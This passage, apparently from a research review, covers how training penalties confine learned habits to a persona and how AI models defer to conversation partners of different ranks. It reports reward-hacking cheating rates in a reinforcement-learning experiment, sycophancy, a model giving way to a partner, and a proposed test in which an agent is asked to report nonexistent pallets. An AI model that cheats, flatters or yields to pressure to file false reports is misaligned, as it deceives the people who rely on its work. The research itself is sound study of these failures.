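Zhao and colleagues tried to confine a habit to its role by adding a penalty during training whenever the model's answers as the default assistant moved away from its original ones. With the penalty, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under prompts not used in training, and rose from 56.0% to 61.0% under the training prompt. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, the penalty cut cheating from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing only a model's last few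 layers limited the spread of unsafe answers but made no difference to sycophancy, which is more relevant to rank.

No study here has trained a model on conversations with deliberately varied ranks, so the argument for doing so is based on the harm from uniform conversation partners. The argument for testing models under several ranks is stronger. In Wang's accounting study, testing only with the colleague would have made it look as if Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never gave way, although it usually gave way to the partner.

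To test an employee agent, researchers could send it the same two requests from a manager, a colleague, a trainee and someone with no stated rank. One request would be harmless, such as moving the stock count to Thursday, and the other would be to report pallets that don't exist. The agent could reasonably give the manager more say over the date, but it should refuse to report nonexistent pallets, whoever asks.
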